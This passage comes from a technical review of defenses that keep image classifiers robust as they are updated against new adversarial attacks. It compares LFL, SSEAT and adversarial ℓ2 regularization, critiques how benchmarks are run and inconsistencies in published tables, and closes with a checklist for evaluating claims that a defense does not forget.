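$L_{AT}$ is the same adversarial training loss as in AIR, D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence, and X′ is the set of images on which the developer compares the old and new models.

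The choice of X′ matters most. AIR uses noisy and blended copies because the old model can misclassify nearly all images altered by the new attack. The more of these images it misclassifies, the less useful it is to distill on them. The CIFAR-10 model that Dai and colleagues trained on ℓ2 attacks had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv. If they had started the StAdv update with distillation on StAdv images, the old model would have supplied a wrong answer for about 98% of them.

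### Less-forgetting learning

Less-forgetting learning (LFL), which Jung, Ju and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares features rather than outputs. In its basic form, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|g_{w_t}(x)-g_{w_{t-1}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where g gives the features just before the final layer and x is a new training image. The original method also freezes the final layer, so an image whose features stay in place keeps its old class.

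Zhou and Hua combined LFL with adversarial training on their two-stage sequences. Each cell gives accuracy after both stages, on the first task and then on the second.

| Sequence | Naive | LFL | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD then FGSM | 17.14 / 60.24 | 24.18 / 46.71 | 42.56 / 49.81 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD then clean | 15.19 / 83.59 | 28.27 / 80.59 | 44.86 / 72.58 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM then PGD | 34.90 / 35.21 | 51.98 / 43.30 | 49.81 / 42.56 |
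| MNIST, PGD then FGSM | 2.56 / 96.96 | 25.05 / 98.40 | 94.29 / 96.72 |
| CIFAR-100, clean then PGD | 40.58 / 17.31 | 19.19 / 13.36 | 46.01 / 22.54 |

On CIFAR-10, after training on PGD and then FGSM, LFL closed only 7.04 points of the 25.42-point gap in PGD accuracy between naive fine-tuning and joint training. It also lost 13.53 points of FGSM accuracy. Freezing the features kept PGD accuracy at 42.51% in the same test. With a third stage of training on clean images, LFL's PGD accuracy was 22.12%, almost the same as the 21.87% after naive fine-tuning.

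LFL probably falls so far behind freezing because it compares features only at the new training images. A frozen network keeps its earlier features for every possible image, but LFL's features can change anywhere between the images compared, which is where PGD searches. In the earlier example of a pixel that fools the network at an increase of 4 but not of 8, FGSM would produce only the increase of 8, so a feature penalty on FGSM images would leave the features at 4 free to change. The results fit this explanation. The LFL network's accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD, by 22.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 73 points on MNIST. LFL did well when PGD came last and the comparison used PGD images.

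LFL fails differently in the CIFAR-100 row. The old model had trained only on clean images, so its features for a PGD image are mostly those of a wrong class. Keeping the new model's features close to those made it worse than naive fine-tuning on both tasks. In the same sequence on CIFAR-10, LFL finished only three or four points below naive fine-tuning on each task. A smaller penalty weight might have reduced the damage.

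### SSEAT's consistency term

Wang and colleagues, who developed the SSEAT replay method, compare the old and new models mainly to protect accuracy on clean images. Their loss for a stored image x is

$$\tfrac12\big(L_{adv}(A_1(x),y;\theta_{t-1})+L_{adv}(A_2(x),y;\theta_t)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f_{\theta_{t-1}}(A_1(x)+\delta_1;\tau)\,\big\|\,\hat f_{\theta_t}(A_2(x)+\delta_2;\tau)\big).$$

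$A_1$ and $A_2$ are two random changes to the image, such as a flip or a crop, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are adversarial perturbations computed against the model in training. Because the perturbations are not computed against the old model, it is more likely to resist them.

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages the two sets of probabilities, measures the KL divergence of each set from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. For the cat, dog and frog probabilities in the AIR example, the KL divergence was about 0.23, while the JS divergence is about 0.05. JS can't exceed 0.69 however much the two models disagree, so a single confident error by the old model has limited influence.

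The temperature τ divides the logits before the network converts them to probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, but 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend a small temperature because adversarially trained networks tend to make low-confidence predictions, and sharper probabilities make the comparison more informative.

In the printed formula, half of the classification loss uses the old weights $\theta_{t-1}$. If those weights stay fixed, that half is nearly constant and contributes little or nothing useful to the update, so the formula may contain an error.

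The complete method applies the JS term only to images from the replay buffer. This is sensible because the old model has already trained on those images or on their attacks, so its answers are worth keeping. Adding the term to replay raised average accuracy on five attacks by about 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.95. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 test images per attack, which gives an accuracy near 75% a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gain on any one attack is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. They also tested SSEAT on static images, so it is unclear whether the term helps against an attacker who knows the final weights.

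### Adversarial ℓ2 regularization

Dai and colleagues take the other approach. Their penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), measures how far an attack can move a model's logits away from the logits for the clean image:

$$s(x)=\max_{z\in C(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2.$$

C(x) is the set of images that the threat model allows for x, h gives the logits, and the penalty is the average of s(x) over the training images. The ℓ2 in the name refers to the distance between logits, and the penalty works with any kind of attack. One training step runs as follows:

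1. Choose an attack for the batch. Without replay this is always the newest one, and with error-weighted replay it may be any known attack.
2. Run ten attack steps to find images that raise the classification loss.
3. Run a second search, within the same limits, for images that move the logits as far as possible. This search takes only one step, to save time.
4. Multiply the average distance by λ, add it to the classification loss, and update the weights.

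For StAdv and ReColor, step 3 keeps the attack's own search procedure and replaces only the quantity it tries to increase.

Suppose a clean cat image has logits of 4.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for frog, and an attack changes them to 2.5, 3.0 and 0.5. The distance between the two sets of logits is √(1.5² + 2.0² + 0.5²), or about 2.55. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 1.27 to the loss. The classification loss on the attacked image is 1.02, so the penalty makes up more than half of the total. The penalty doesn't use the label, and it would be just as large if the attack had moved the logits the same distance without changing the answer.

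TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has a similar term based on the KL divergence. Variation regularization, one of the baselines, penalizes the largest distance between any two attacked versions of an image. This distance is always between one and two times the ALR value.

The penalty can fall without any gain in robustness. If a network halves all its logits, the ALR value also halves, but the network's predicted class for each image stays the same. The classification loss works against this shrinkage, but a developer still has to judge the model by its accuracy under attack.

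### The bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues justify ALR with a theorem about two attacks on one model h. Let $L_1(h)$ and $L_2(h)$ be its expected losses under the two attacks, with $L_1$ the larger. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds $M_2$ and that moving the logits by some distance changes the loss by at most $M_1$ times that distance. Then, for n independently drawn images and with probability at least 1 − ρ,

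$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+D,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the largest logit movements s(x) under attacks 1 and 2, and $D=M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$. The proof has four steps:

1. For each image, take the worst loss under attack 1 minus the worst loss under attack 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, the average over n images lies within D of the true gap.
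2. For each image, the two losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the two attacked sets of logits.
3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from the first set to the clean logits plus the distance from the clean logits to the second set.
4. Replace each of these distances with the largest one its attack can achieve.

The printed D appears to be too small by a factor of two, because the difference in step 1 can lie anywhere between $-M_2$ and $M_2$, a range twice as wide as the proof uses. For 10,000 images, a loss between 0 and 1, and ρ = 0.05, D should be about 0.027 rather than 0.014. This doesn't affect the argument for the penalty.

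The theorem doesn't directly limit differences in accuracy because classification error, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, doesn't meet its assumptions. Classification error is bounded, but it jumps when the answer changes and so has no finite $M_1$. The cross-entropy loss used in training has an $M_1$ of about 1.41, but the upper bound on that loss depends on how large the logits can get. The theorem's bound on the loss gap is also loose. If one attack moves the logits by 1 on average and the other by 3, the bound is about 5.7, while a model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only 2.3.

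Even a tight bound would leave out part of what a developer wants to know, because the theorem compares two attacks on the same model. Forgetting compares an attack on two models, the old and the new. If attack 1 is the earlier one and attack 2 the new one, the increase in loss on the earlier attack is

$$L_1(h_{new})-L_1(h_{old})=\big[L_1(h_{new})-L_2(h_{new})\big]+\big[L_2(h_{new})-L_1(h_{old})\big].$$

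The theorem limits only the first bracket. The second compares how well the new model handles the new attack with how well the old model handled the earlier one, and it could still be large. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to comparisons between different models.

The first bracket of the bound adds the logit movement caused by each of the two attacks. A penalty computed on the new attack directly reduces one of these terms. Movement under the earlier attack may also shrink if the attacks affect similar features, but it may grow instead. Replay addresses this by also applying the penalty to an earlier attack in each batch that uses it.

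### Results on the CIFAR-10 sequence

Dai and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 sequence with ALR in the initial training (λ = 1) and in each ten-epoch update (λ = 0.5). Rows marked "yes" show updates with error-weighted replay. The other updates used only the newest attack, and both runs started from the model in the first row.

| Training so far | Replay | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union, known | Hours |
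|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none yet | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 17.17 |
| then StAdv | no | 87.24 | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 | 4.24 |
| then ℓ∞ | no | 88.74 | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.66 | 2.26 |
| then ReColor | no | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
| then StAdv | yes | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 3.47 |
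| then ℓ∞ | yes | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 2.87 |
| then ReColor | yes | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

The StAdv update without replay reduced ℓ2 accuracy by 7.62 points with the penalty and 24.25 points without it. Each drop is the sum of the two brackets above, with error rates in place of the training loss. Without the penalty, the new model's ℓ2 error was 9.05 points above its StAdv error, which was 15.20 points above the old model's ℓ2 error. With the penalty, these differences were −0.72 and 8.34 points. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from a smaller gap between the two attacks, and the rest came from learning StAdv better.

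The initial training produced the largest change. Before training on StAdv, the model with the penalty had 48.23% accuracy under that attack, compared with 2.08% for the model without the penalty. The penalized model's union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.27%, but three updates without replay cut it to 19.20%. Without replay, skipping those updates would have protected the model better against an attacker who can choose among the four.

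The ALR run without replay lost most of its robustness in the last update. After the ℓ∞ update, its union accuracy on known attacks was 36.66%, slightly higher than MAX replay without a penalty (35.18%). Training on ReColor alone then reduced StAdv accuracy by 21.56 points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 14.65 points. Mean forgetting at the end was 19.55 points, not far below the 22.22 points of naive fine-tuning. With error-weighted replay, it was 2.85 points with ALR and 2.59 without. On this sequence, ALR mostly raised the starting level of robustness and did little to reduce the drop from peak to final robustness. ALR with replay still ended with a higher union accuracy than the same replay without the penalty (34.92% compared with 29.44%).

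### Comparing ALR with MAX replay

Training with ALR and error-weighted replay took 26.86 hours in total. Dai and colleagues compare this with the 50 hours or more that it took to train from scratch with AVG or MAX. MAX fine-tuning, which adds no penalty, is a closer comparison, and its four stages in their table add up to 26.75 hours.

| Procedure | Unaltered | Average | Union | Total hours | Hours for the last update |
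|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-weighted replay with ALR | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 | 3.35 |
| MAX replay without a penalty | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.75 | 8.45 |

MAX is 1.10 points better on the union, and ALR is 1.14 points better on the average, but both differences are small. ALR's clearest accuracy advantage is 3.98 points on unaltered images.

Most of ALR's total training time is initial training, which happens before deployment. Its three updates took 9.69 hours altogether, while the three MAX updates took 18.07, and a defender under attack cares mainly about the updates. ALR's total is uncertain because the paper lists the initial training at 17.17 hours in one table and 11.15 in another, with identical accuracies. With the lower figure, the whole sequence took 20.84 hours.

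Longer updates close the gap in union accuracy. With 25 epochs per update, ALR reached 36.83% and MAX 36.87%, but the last update took 7.78 hours with ALR and 21.44 hours with MAX.

Applying the penalty to the features before the final layer gave a slightly higher union accuracy. With λ = 5 and ten-epoch updates, it ended at 37.15%, close to the 37.44% that MAX reached when trained from scratch. Accuracy on unaltered images was 3.68 points lower than with the penalty on logits. The theorem carries over to this version, because a final linear layer can increase the distance between two feature vectors only by a limited factor that depends on its weights.

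### Penalties in initial training and in updates

The main sequence uses ALR at every stage, so Dai and colleagues ran separate experiments to find out where it helps. In one, they applied a penalty only during initial training and tested the model on the four attacks from the sequence and eight others, including simulated snow, distorted pixels and colored polygons drawn over the image.

They also tried two penalties that need less computation because they replace the search in step 3 with uniform or Gaussian noise. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for models trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

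| Penalty | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union, twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 1.31 |
| ALR | 83.18 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 5.52 |
| Uniform noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 8.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65 | 46.12 | 34.57 | 6.28 |

Every penalty improved robustness to attacks the model had not trained on. The noise penalties gave the best union accuracy but lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on the ℓ∞ attack used in training, while ALR did not lower it. For these tests, Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks and left out Square Attack, so the ℓ∞ figures may be a little high.

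ALR's benefit depends heavily on its weight, λ. For CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ2, StAdv accuracy was 0.79% without the penalty, 4.29% with λ = 0.2 and 17.44% with λ = 0.5. The model for the main sequence reached 48.23% with λ = 1. The benefit also depends on the initial attack. When Dai and colleagues started from the snow, pixel or polygon attack, the union accuracy over twelve attacks was 0% with or without ALR.

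The other experiment applied the penalty only during updates. ImageNette models were first trained without any penalty on one of twelve attacks, then fine-tuned separately for each of twelve new attacks, giving 144 pairs. When the new attack was the same type as the old one, it had a larger budget. All updates used error-weighted replay. ALR raised union accuracy over the two attacks by at least one point in most pairs, with gains of 8.66 points for StAdv followed by the polygon attack and 7.85 points for ℓ2 followed by snow.

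Despite these gains, ALR did not consistently reduce forgetting. Accuracy on the initial attack rose for some attack pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. ALR more consistently improved accuracy on the new attack, but clean accuracy usually dropped.

Random-noise penalties during updates generally lowered accuracy on the initial attack, on the new one and on the union. Dai and colleagues suggest that noise penalties reduce performance on the attacks the model is training on. In initial training, broader protection can make up for that loss, but an update exists mainly to learn the new attack. Random noise also differs from a real attack, as with AIR's noisy copies, so the penalty does little about the perturbations an attacker would choose. A developer short of compute could use noise in the initial training but would do better to switch to ALR, or to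 no penalty, for the updates.

### Other datasets and attack orders

Dai and colleagues also ran the four-attack sequence on ImageNette and CIFAR-100. They tested a second attack order on every dataset: ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2. The table gives union accuracy over all four attacks after the last ten-epoch update.

| Dataset, first attack | Newest attack only | Newest only, ALR | Error-weighted replay | Error-weighted, ALR | MAX replay |
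|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.49 | 19.20 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78 | 24.19 | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 22.55 | 35.62 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29 | 42.96 | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 1.42 | 3.83 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92 | 7.99 | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 |

Adding ALR to error-weighted replay improved results by more than five points in two of the six settings, by about one point in two more, and by almost nothing in another. On CIFAR-100 starting from ℓ2, it lowered them by 2.46 points. MAX replay without a penalty had the highest union accuracy in five settings. ALR's advantage over MAX is therefore mostly speed, since its updates stay short as the number of known attacks grows.

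ALR is riskier without replay because it then restrains the logits only under the newest attack. On CIFAR-100, a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks with ALR had 28.01% accuracy under them. After an update on StAdv alone with ALR, its StAdv accuracy was 35.21%, about 11 points higher than without the penalty. But its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 3.81%, compared with 15.43% after the same update without the penalty. A 25-epoch run ended even lower, at 2.60%, so the drop was probably not an accident of one short run.

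Dai and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-100 results to the difficulty of resisting several attacks on that dataset, where even the best models classify only about a third of images correctly under StAdv and a quarter under ℓ∞. They didn't test ALR together with MAX replay, which trains the model on the most damaging known attack for each image. A defender with enough time for a MAX update therefore has no evidence that adding ALR would help.

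## Benchmarks for continual defense and how to read their results

Dai and colleagues could compare ALR with MAX replay because they ran both on the same attacks, in the same order, with the same tests. Scores from different papers can rarely be compared this way. For example, "accuracy under PGD" can mean accuracy against an attacker who knows the final weights, or accuracy on a fixed set of images made for another network before the updates began.

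### How researchers tested six methods

The first table compares what each method had to learn and what the defender could use.

| Method | Datasets | Attacks and order | Data for each new attack | What the defender may keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Two or three stages of clean images, FGSM and PGD, in both directions | A labeled training set | The old model |
| CAD | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 | PGD, then eight others | Ten examples per class | One average feature vector per class and attack |
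| SSEAT | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Five per run, in several orders | 1,000 images | Up to 1,000 images and the old model |
| DDeR | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Five or seven attacks, or ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | The training set, altered by the attack | Feature statistics for each stage and some old weights |
| Few-shot method | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Five, seven or ten attacks | Usually ten examples per class | Four Gaussian clusters per class and attack |
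| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNette | Two orders of ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor | The whole training set | All training images and the code of every attack |

On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues use 50,000 training images for each new attack, SSEAT uses 1,000, and CAD and the few-shot method use 100 each. The second table compares the tests.

| Method | Attack's identity at test time | What the attacker knows | Model the test attacks target | Main metric |
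|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Available, but the classifier doesn't use it | Everything | Probably the final one, for FGSM and PGD | Accuracy on each task after the last stage, beside joint training |
| CAD | Hidden | Architecture and training data, but not the defense | The original, undefended classifier | Average accuracy over the attacks so far |
| SSEAT | Not used | Black-box | Unnamed; the images predate the updates | Accuracy on each attack after the last stage |
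| DDeR | Hidden | Not stated | Not stated | Accuracy on each attack after the last stage |
| Few-shot method | Not stated in the supplement | Not stated in the supplement | Not stated in the supplement | Accuracy on each attack after the last stage |
| Dai and colleagues | Not used | Everything | The final one | Accuracy on each attack, average, union and hours |

Zhou and Hua define their task so that the model may be told which attack it faces during testing. AIR doesn't need this information, but another method tested under the same definition could train a separate classifier for each attack and always pick the right one. Real attackers don't reveal which attack they used, which is why DDeR needs its sentinel.

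The sequences also differ in variety. Nine of the eleven attacks that Wang and colleagues list for SSEAT are versions of the same gradient search for ℓ∞ perturbations. BIM, for example, is nearly the same as PGD without the random starting point. Training a model on BIM after PGD is unlikely to make it forget PGD, so good results on such a sequence are weak evidence that a defense prevents forgetting. CAD's CIFAR-10 sequence covers four norms, and only Dai and colleagues include attacks that bend or recolor the image.

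None of the metrics in the last column measures forgetting directly. CAD's ImageNet-100 experiment tests each attack only at the stage when it appears, and the SSEAT paper objects to this kind of test because it can't detect later losses. SSEAT's own metric reports final accuracies without the earlier peaks needed to calculate those losses.

CAD's running average also doesn't separate forgetting from low accuracy on a new attack. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 82.8% over eight attacks to 78.2% over nine. The accuracies on the eight attacks add up to 662.4 and those on the nine to 703.8, a difference of 41.4. CAD may therefore have kept its accuracy on the first eight attacks and reached 41.4% on the ninth, or it may have reached 70% on the ninth and lost an average of 3.6 points on each of the others. Dai and colleagues publish the accuracy on every attack after every stage, so readers can calculate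 the forgetting.

### Shared benchmarks

Researchers have no common benchmark or leaderboard for defenses that learn a sequence of attacks. The closest thing is a pair of attack sequences used to test DDeR and reused for the few-shot method. One consists of FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool, and the other of seven attacks from FGSM to DIM. Several of the same people worked on both methods and on SSEAT, so these sequences are one group's convention.

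RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for adversarial robustness, ranks more than 120 image classifiers, mainly by accuracy under AutoAttack. It covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations and common corruptions. Each entry is a model with no history of updates, so the leaderboard can't show forgetting. It can still help readers check whether reported results are plausible, because it shows what the best models achieve under a fixed norm and perturbation budget.

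### Which model the test attacks target

You can often tell from the notation in a methods section whether researchers regenerated their attacks. Dai and colleagues write an attacked image as P(x, y, h), where h is the current model, so the image changes when the model does. In a footnote on CAD, Wang and colleagues write it as A(x, y, f), where f is the original, undefended classifier.

The same choice affects CAD's baselines. An adversarially trained network is both the classifier and the defense, so CAD's attacker, who knows only the classifier, would know the whole defense. Wang and colleagues instead report these baselines under black-box attacks. CAD's 11.9-point lead over the best of them therefore does not show how the two systems compare when an attacker can compute gradients through them.

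The SSEAT algorithm takes the adversarial images for every stage as input, so they exist before the first update. They were made with a standard attack library, 100 per class, and the SSEAT paper describes the final test as black-box.

The methods section for AIR is less clear about whether attack examples were regenerated, because Zhou and Hua define each attack as a training set and a test set. After naive training on PGD and then FGSM, the MNIST network classified 2.56% of images correctly under PGD, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy that far below chance almost requires an attack aimed at the network itself, so Zhou and Hua probably regenerated their PGD examples. This applies only to the main experiments, since their AutoAttack training used images made on another network.

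The DDeR paper describes generating training and test data with each attack but doesn't name the attacked model. Its seven-attack ImageNet experiment suggests that the attacked model wasn't the final one. DDeR's accuracy was 60.71% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and 64.14% under DIM with a budget of 16/255. DIM takes ten steps and can change each pixel twice as much, so a DIM attack regenerated against the final model should lower accuracy more than FGSM does.

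Even an attack that researchers regenerate can be too weak. In their test on three norms, Wang and colleagues ran only five steps for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and fifteen for ℓ1, while the versions of PGD in AutoAttack take 100. The reported union accuracy also equals the ℓ1 accuracy in all seven rows of the table for that test. A true union would match only if, for every method, each image that survived the ℓ1 attack also survived the other two. More likely, "union" means the lowest of the three accuracies, which saved results for each image would confirm or rule out.

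A static test, which uses a fixed collection of images, is appropriate if a platform wants to know whether its model recognizes altered images that already circulate online.

### Warning signs in the few-shot results

Wang and colleagues published the few-shot method at CVPR 2026, a major computer-vision conference. *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* contains twelve tables, and several of their numbers are hard to reconcile with attacks on the final model.

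AutoAttack combines four attacks, so it should leave accuracy no higher than a single strong attack does at the same budget. Yet accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under CW in seven of the 21 rows in three of the supplement's tables. For the few-shot method on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 70.77% under AutoAttack and 68.43% under CW.

The two attacks may have had different limits. For DDeR, the developers list CW settings of 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01 but no budget, which fits the original CW attack, a search for a small ℓ2 change. If they used that attack here too, either score could be the higher one. But a thorough search without a size limit should fool the model on nearly every image, so an accuracy of 68.43% would still need explaining.

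A gap of 2.34 points could also be due to chance with 1,000 test images, as in the SSEAT experiments. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers could settle both questions by stating the number of images and running both attacks against the final model with the same norm and budget.

A third explanation is that the test images were made to attack another network. AutoAttack's advantage comes from adapting closely to the model under attack, and much of that advantage disappears when a different model classifies the images. This would also explain why, on CIFAR-10, the baseline AWP, an existing form of adversarial training, had 64.10% accuracy under PGD but only 48.67% under FGSM, normally the weaker attack. That gap is too large to be noise.

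**AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.** The few-shot method's 70.77% is also remarkably high. In a copy of a RobustBench leaderboard included in Carlini's *Initial Query* (2024), the top two entries had 71.07% and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both used a very large network trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. The leaderboard has changed since then, so the best score today is probably higher, but these entries show how much data and computation it took to reach about 71%.

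The few-shot method used 100 adversarial images for each of five attacks, yet it would rank between those two entries. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy is also unusually small:

| Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry in the 2024 copy | 93.27 | 71.07 | 22.20 |
| Few-shot method | 78.06 | 70.77 | 7.29 |
| SSEAT, ten examples per class | 70.36 | 64.87 | 5.49 |

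SSEAT loses even less accuracy than the few-shot method, so the explanation is probably the test rather than any one defense. The attack may have had a budget below 8/255, in which case the comparison with RobustBench doesn't apply. The images may also have been static. Running standard AutoAttack at 8/255 on the final weights would distinguish these possibilities from a real breakthrough and would take only hours.

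Another table in the supplement reports accuracy on ImageNet under PGD attacks, labeling 16/255 as the strong budget and 8/255 as the weak one. With 50 steps, the few-shot method's accuracy is 55.78% under the strong attack and 27.66% under the weak one. This order is reversed because, as in Zhou and Hua's test with two budgets, a good attack can't do less damage with the larger budget. Accuracy is also higher with 50 steps than with 20.

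The DDeR paper contains the same numbers in the opposite order:

| Row | 16/255, 50 steps | 16/255, 20 steps | 8/255, 50 steps | 8/255, 20 steps | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot method, supplement | 55.78 | 51.03 | 27.66 | 24.12 | 62.30 |
| DDeR, DDeR paper | 24.12 | 27.66 | 51.03 | 55.78 | 62.30 |
| PGD training, supplement | 52.31 | 47.95 | 25.84 | 22.71 | 60.42 |
| PGD training, DDeR paper | 22.71 | 25.84 | 47.95 | 52.31 | 60.42 |

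Six of the seven rows match in this way, all except the baseline LBGAT. Swapped column labels would explain why the stronger attack seems weaker, but not why two different methods have the same five scores to two decimal places.

The most innocent explanation is that an older table ended up in the supplement by mistake, perhaps as an unreplaced template. The PGD baseline supports this, since its clean accuracy in the disputed table is 60.42%, close to its 60.12% in the DDeR paper's main comparison but far from its 46.87% in the supplement's own five-attack experiment. However, the few-shot method's 62.30% is near its scores elsewhere in the supplement (62.18% and 64.51%) and well below DDeR's other scores (70.34% and 75.92%), so it isn't certain which method the shared row describes.

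The original experiment logs or a corrected table would settle the matter. Until either is available, readers should not use the supplement's table as evidence about the few-shot method, and should treat the matching row in the DDeR paper with caution.

The text and tables also disagree on a smaller point. The supplement claims a gain of more than five points under PGD on CIFAR-100 and "even larger gains" on CIFAR-10, but in its tables the lead over the second-best method is larger on CIFAR-100 (10.49 points) than on CIFAR-10 (6.24 points). This doesn't change any conclusion, but it suggests that nobody checked the text against the final numbers.

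### SSEAT's scores in different papers

Of these methods, only SSEAT appears as a baseline in more than one later paper, and its scores vary widely. Each row of the table gives accuracy after the last stage.

| Dataset and source | Images per new attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSEAT paper | 1,000 | 74.86 | 78.35 | – | 81.92 |
| CIFAR-10, SSEAT paper | 100 | 72.53 | 75.35 | – | 81.50 |
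| CIFAR-10, few-shot supplement | 100 | 60.03 | 63.67 | 64.87 | 70.36 |
| ImageNet, DDeR paper | The training set | 56.84 | 57.36 | 59.41 | 61.01 |
| ImageNet, few-shot supplement | About 10,000 | 36.28 | 30.23 | 25.94 | 51.14 |
| ImageNet, few-shot supplement | 100 or fewer, from ten classes | 28.34 | 22.15 | 18.92 | 42.02 |

On ImageNet, SSEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack falls by more than 30 points between the DDeR paper and the few-shot supplement, while its accuracy on unaltered images falls by about 10. Less data is the obvious cause, but the order of the attacks also changes. SSEAT does best under AutoAttack and worst under FGSM in the DDeR paper, but worst under AutoAttack in the supplement, which uses 10,000 images or fewer. This pattern could arise if the attacks were static, because a large training set would give the network many chances to learn what AutoAttack's images look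 like. A real gain in robustness should leave AutoAttack as the hardest of the gradient attacks.

Data can't be the whole explanation, because SSEAT's results on CIFAR-10 vary even with the same number of images. With 100 images per stage, SSEAT got 75.35% under PGD in one run, while the supplement reports 63.67%. The attack sequence in the first run used simpler gradient attacks, and the one in the second included CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. The networks may differ too.

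SSEAT's original limit of 1,000 images would be ten per class on CIFAR-100, the same as in the few-shot experiments. SSEAT's PGD accuracy was 58.34% in the original paper and 45.19% in the supplement. A lead over SSEAT is therefore meaningful only within one table, where the researchers presumably gave every method the same data and attacks.

### Independent reproductions

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of AIR, CAD, SSEAT, DDeR or the few-shot method under the original conditions. The later papers also leave AIR out of their main comparisons, although the CAD and DDeR papers discuss it.

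In *Adversarial Defense Methods*, Moshfegh re-implemented AIR, naive adversarial training, LFL, EWC, frozen features and joint training. The repository's description gives instructions and settings that could help with a reproduction, but no accuracies.

Anyone who uses it should first change the example settings, which select MNIST but set the budget to 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. Zhou and Hua used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, almost ten times larger, with 40 steps. The example also trains on FGSM and then PGD, the order in which Zhou and Hua's naively trained MNIST network lost almost none of its earlier robustness. A run with these settings could make every method look equally good. Reproducing the main finding requires the original budget and training on PGD before FGSM.

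The experiments by Dai and colleagues are easier to check because their code is public and their tests use standard attacks. An online summary of the few-shot paper by Wang and colleagues also links to a code repository. If the repository includes trained weights, others could run AutoAttack on them without retraining.

The broader findings have better support. Zhou and Hua, Croce and Hein, and Dai and colleagues all saw naive fine-tuning remove earlier robustness, and the last two groups agree that brief replay helps. They used different networks and attacks, so their agreement is more convincing than a large improvement in one paper.

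### A checklist for claims that a defense does not forget

1. **Identify the target of each test attack.** It should be the final model, including every router, detector or extra classifier. If the paper doesn't say, assume that the robust accuracies could be too high.
2. **Compare attacked and clean accuracy.** Accuracy under attack should never be higher. If it is, the test images were almost certainly made for another model.
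3. **Check the order of the attacks.** Accuracy should fall, or at least not rise, with a larger budget or more steps. Allow for noise of about three points with 1,000 test images and one point with 10,000.
4. **Look for accuracy after every stage.** Without it, you can't compute the forgetting.
5. **Find out how the researchers computed union accuracy.** If it always equals the lowest accuracy in the row, it is probably just the minimum.
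6. **Ask for two reference models.** The paper should include a naively fine-tuned model and a jointly trained one, both with the same architecture as the defense. The naive model also needs the same initial training.
7. **Consider how different the attacks are.** A sequence of FGSM, BIM and PGD says little about a spatial attack. The paper should include at least one attack of a different kind and more than one order.
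8. **Match the assumptions to your own situation.** Check how many examples the method needs, what it stores, and whether it receives the attack's identity at test time.
9. **Compare the score with published models.** For a standard norm and budget, look up the RobustBench entries for the same dataset. A small model with little data that matches the leaders needs an independent test.
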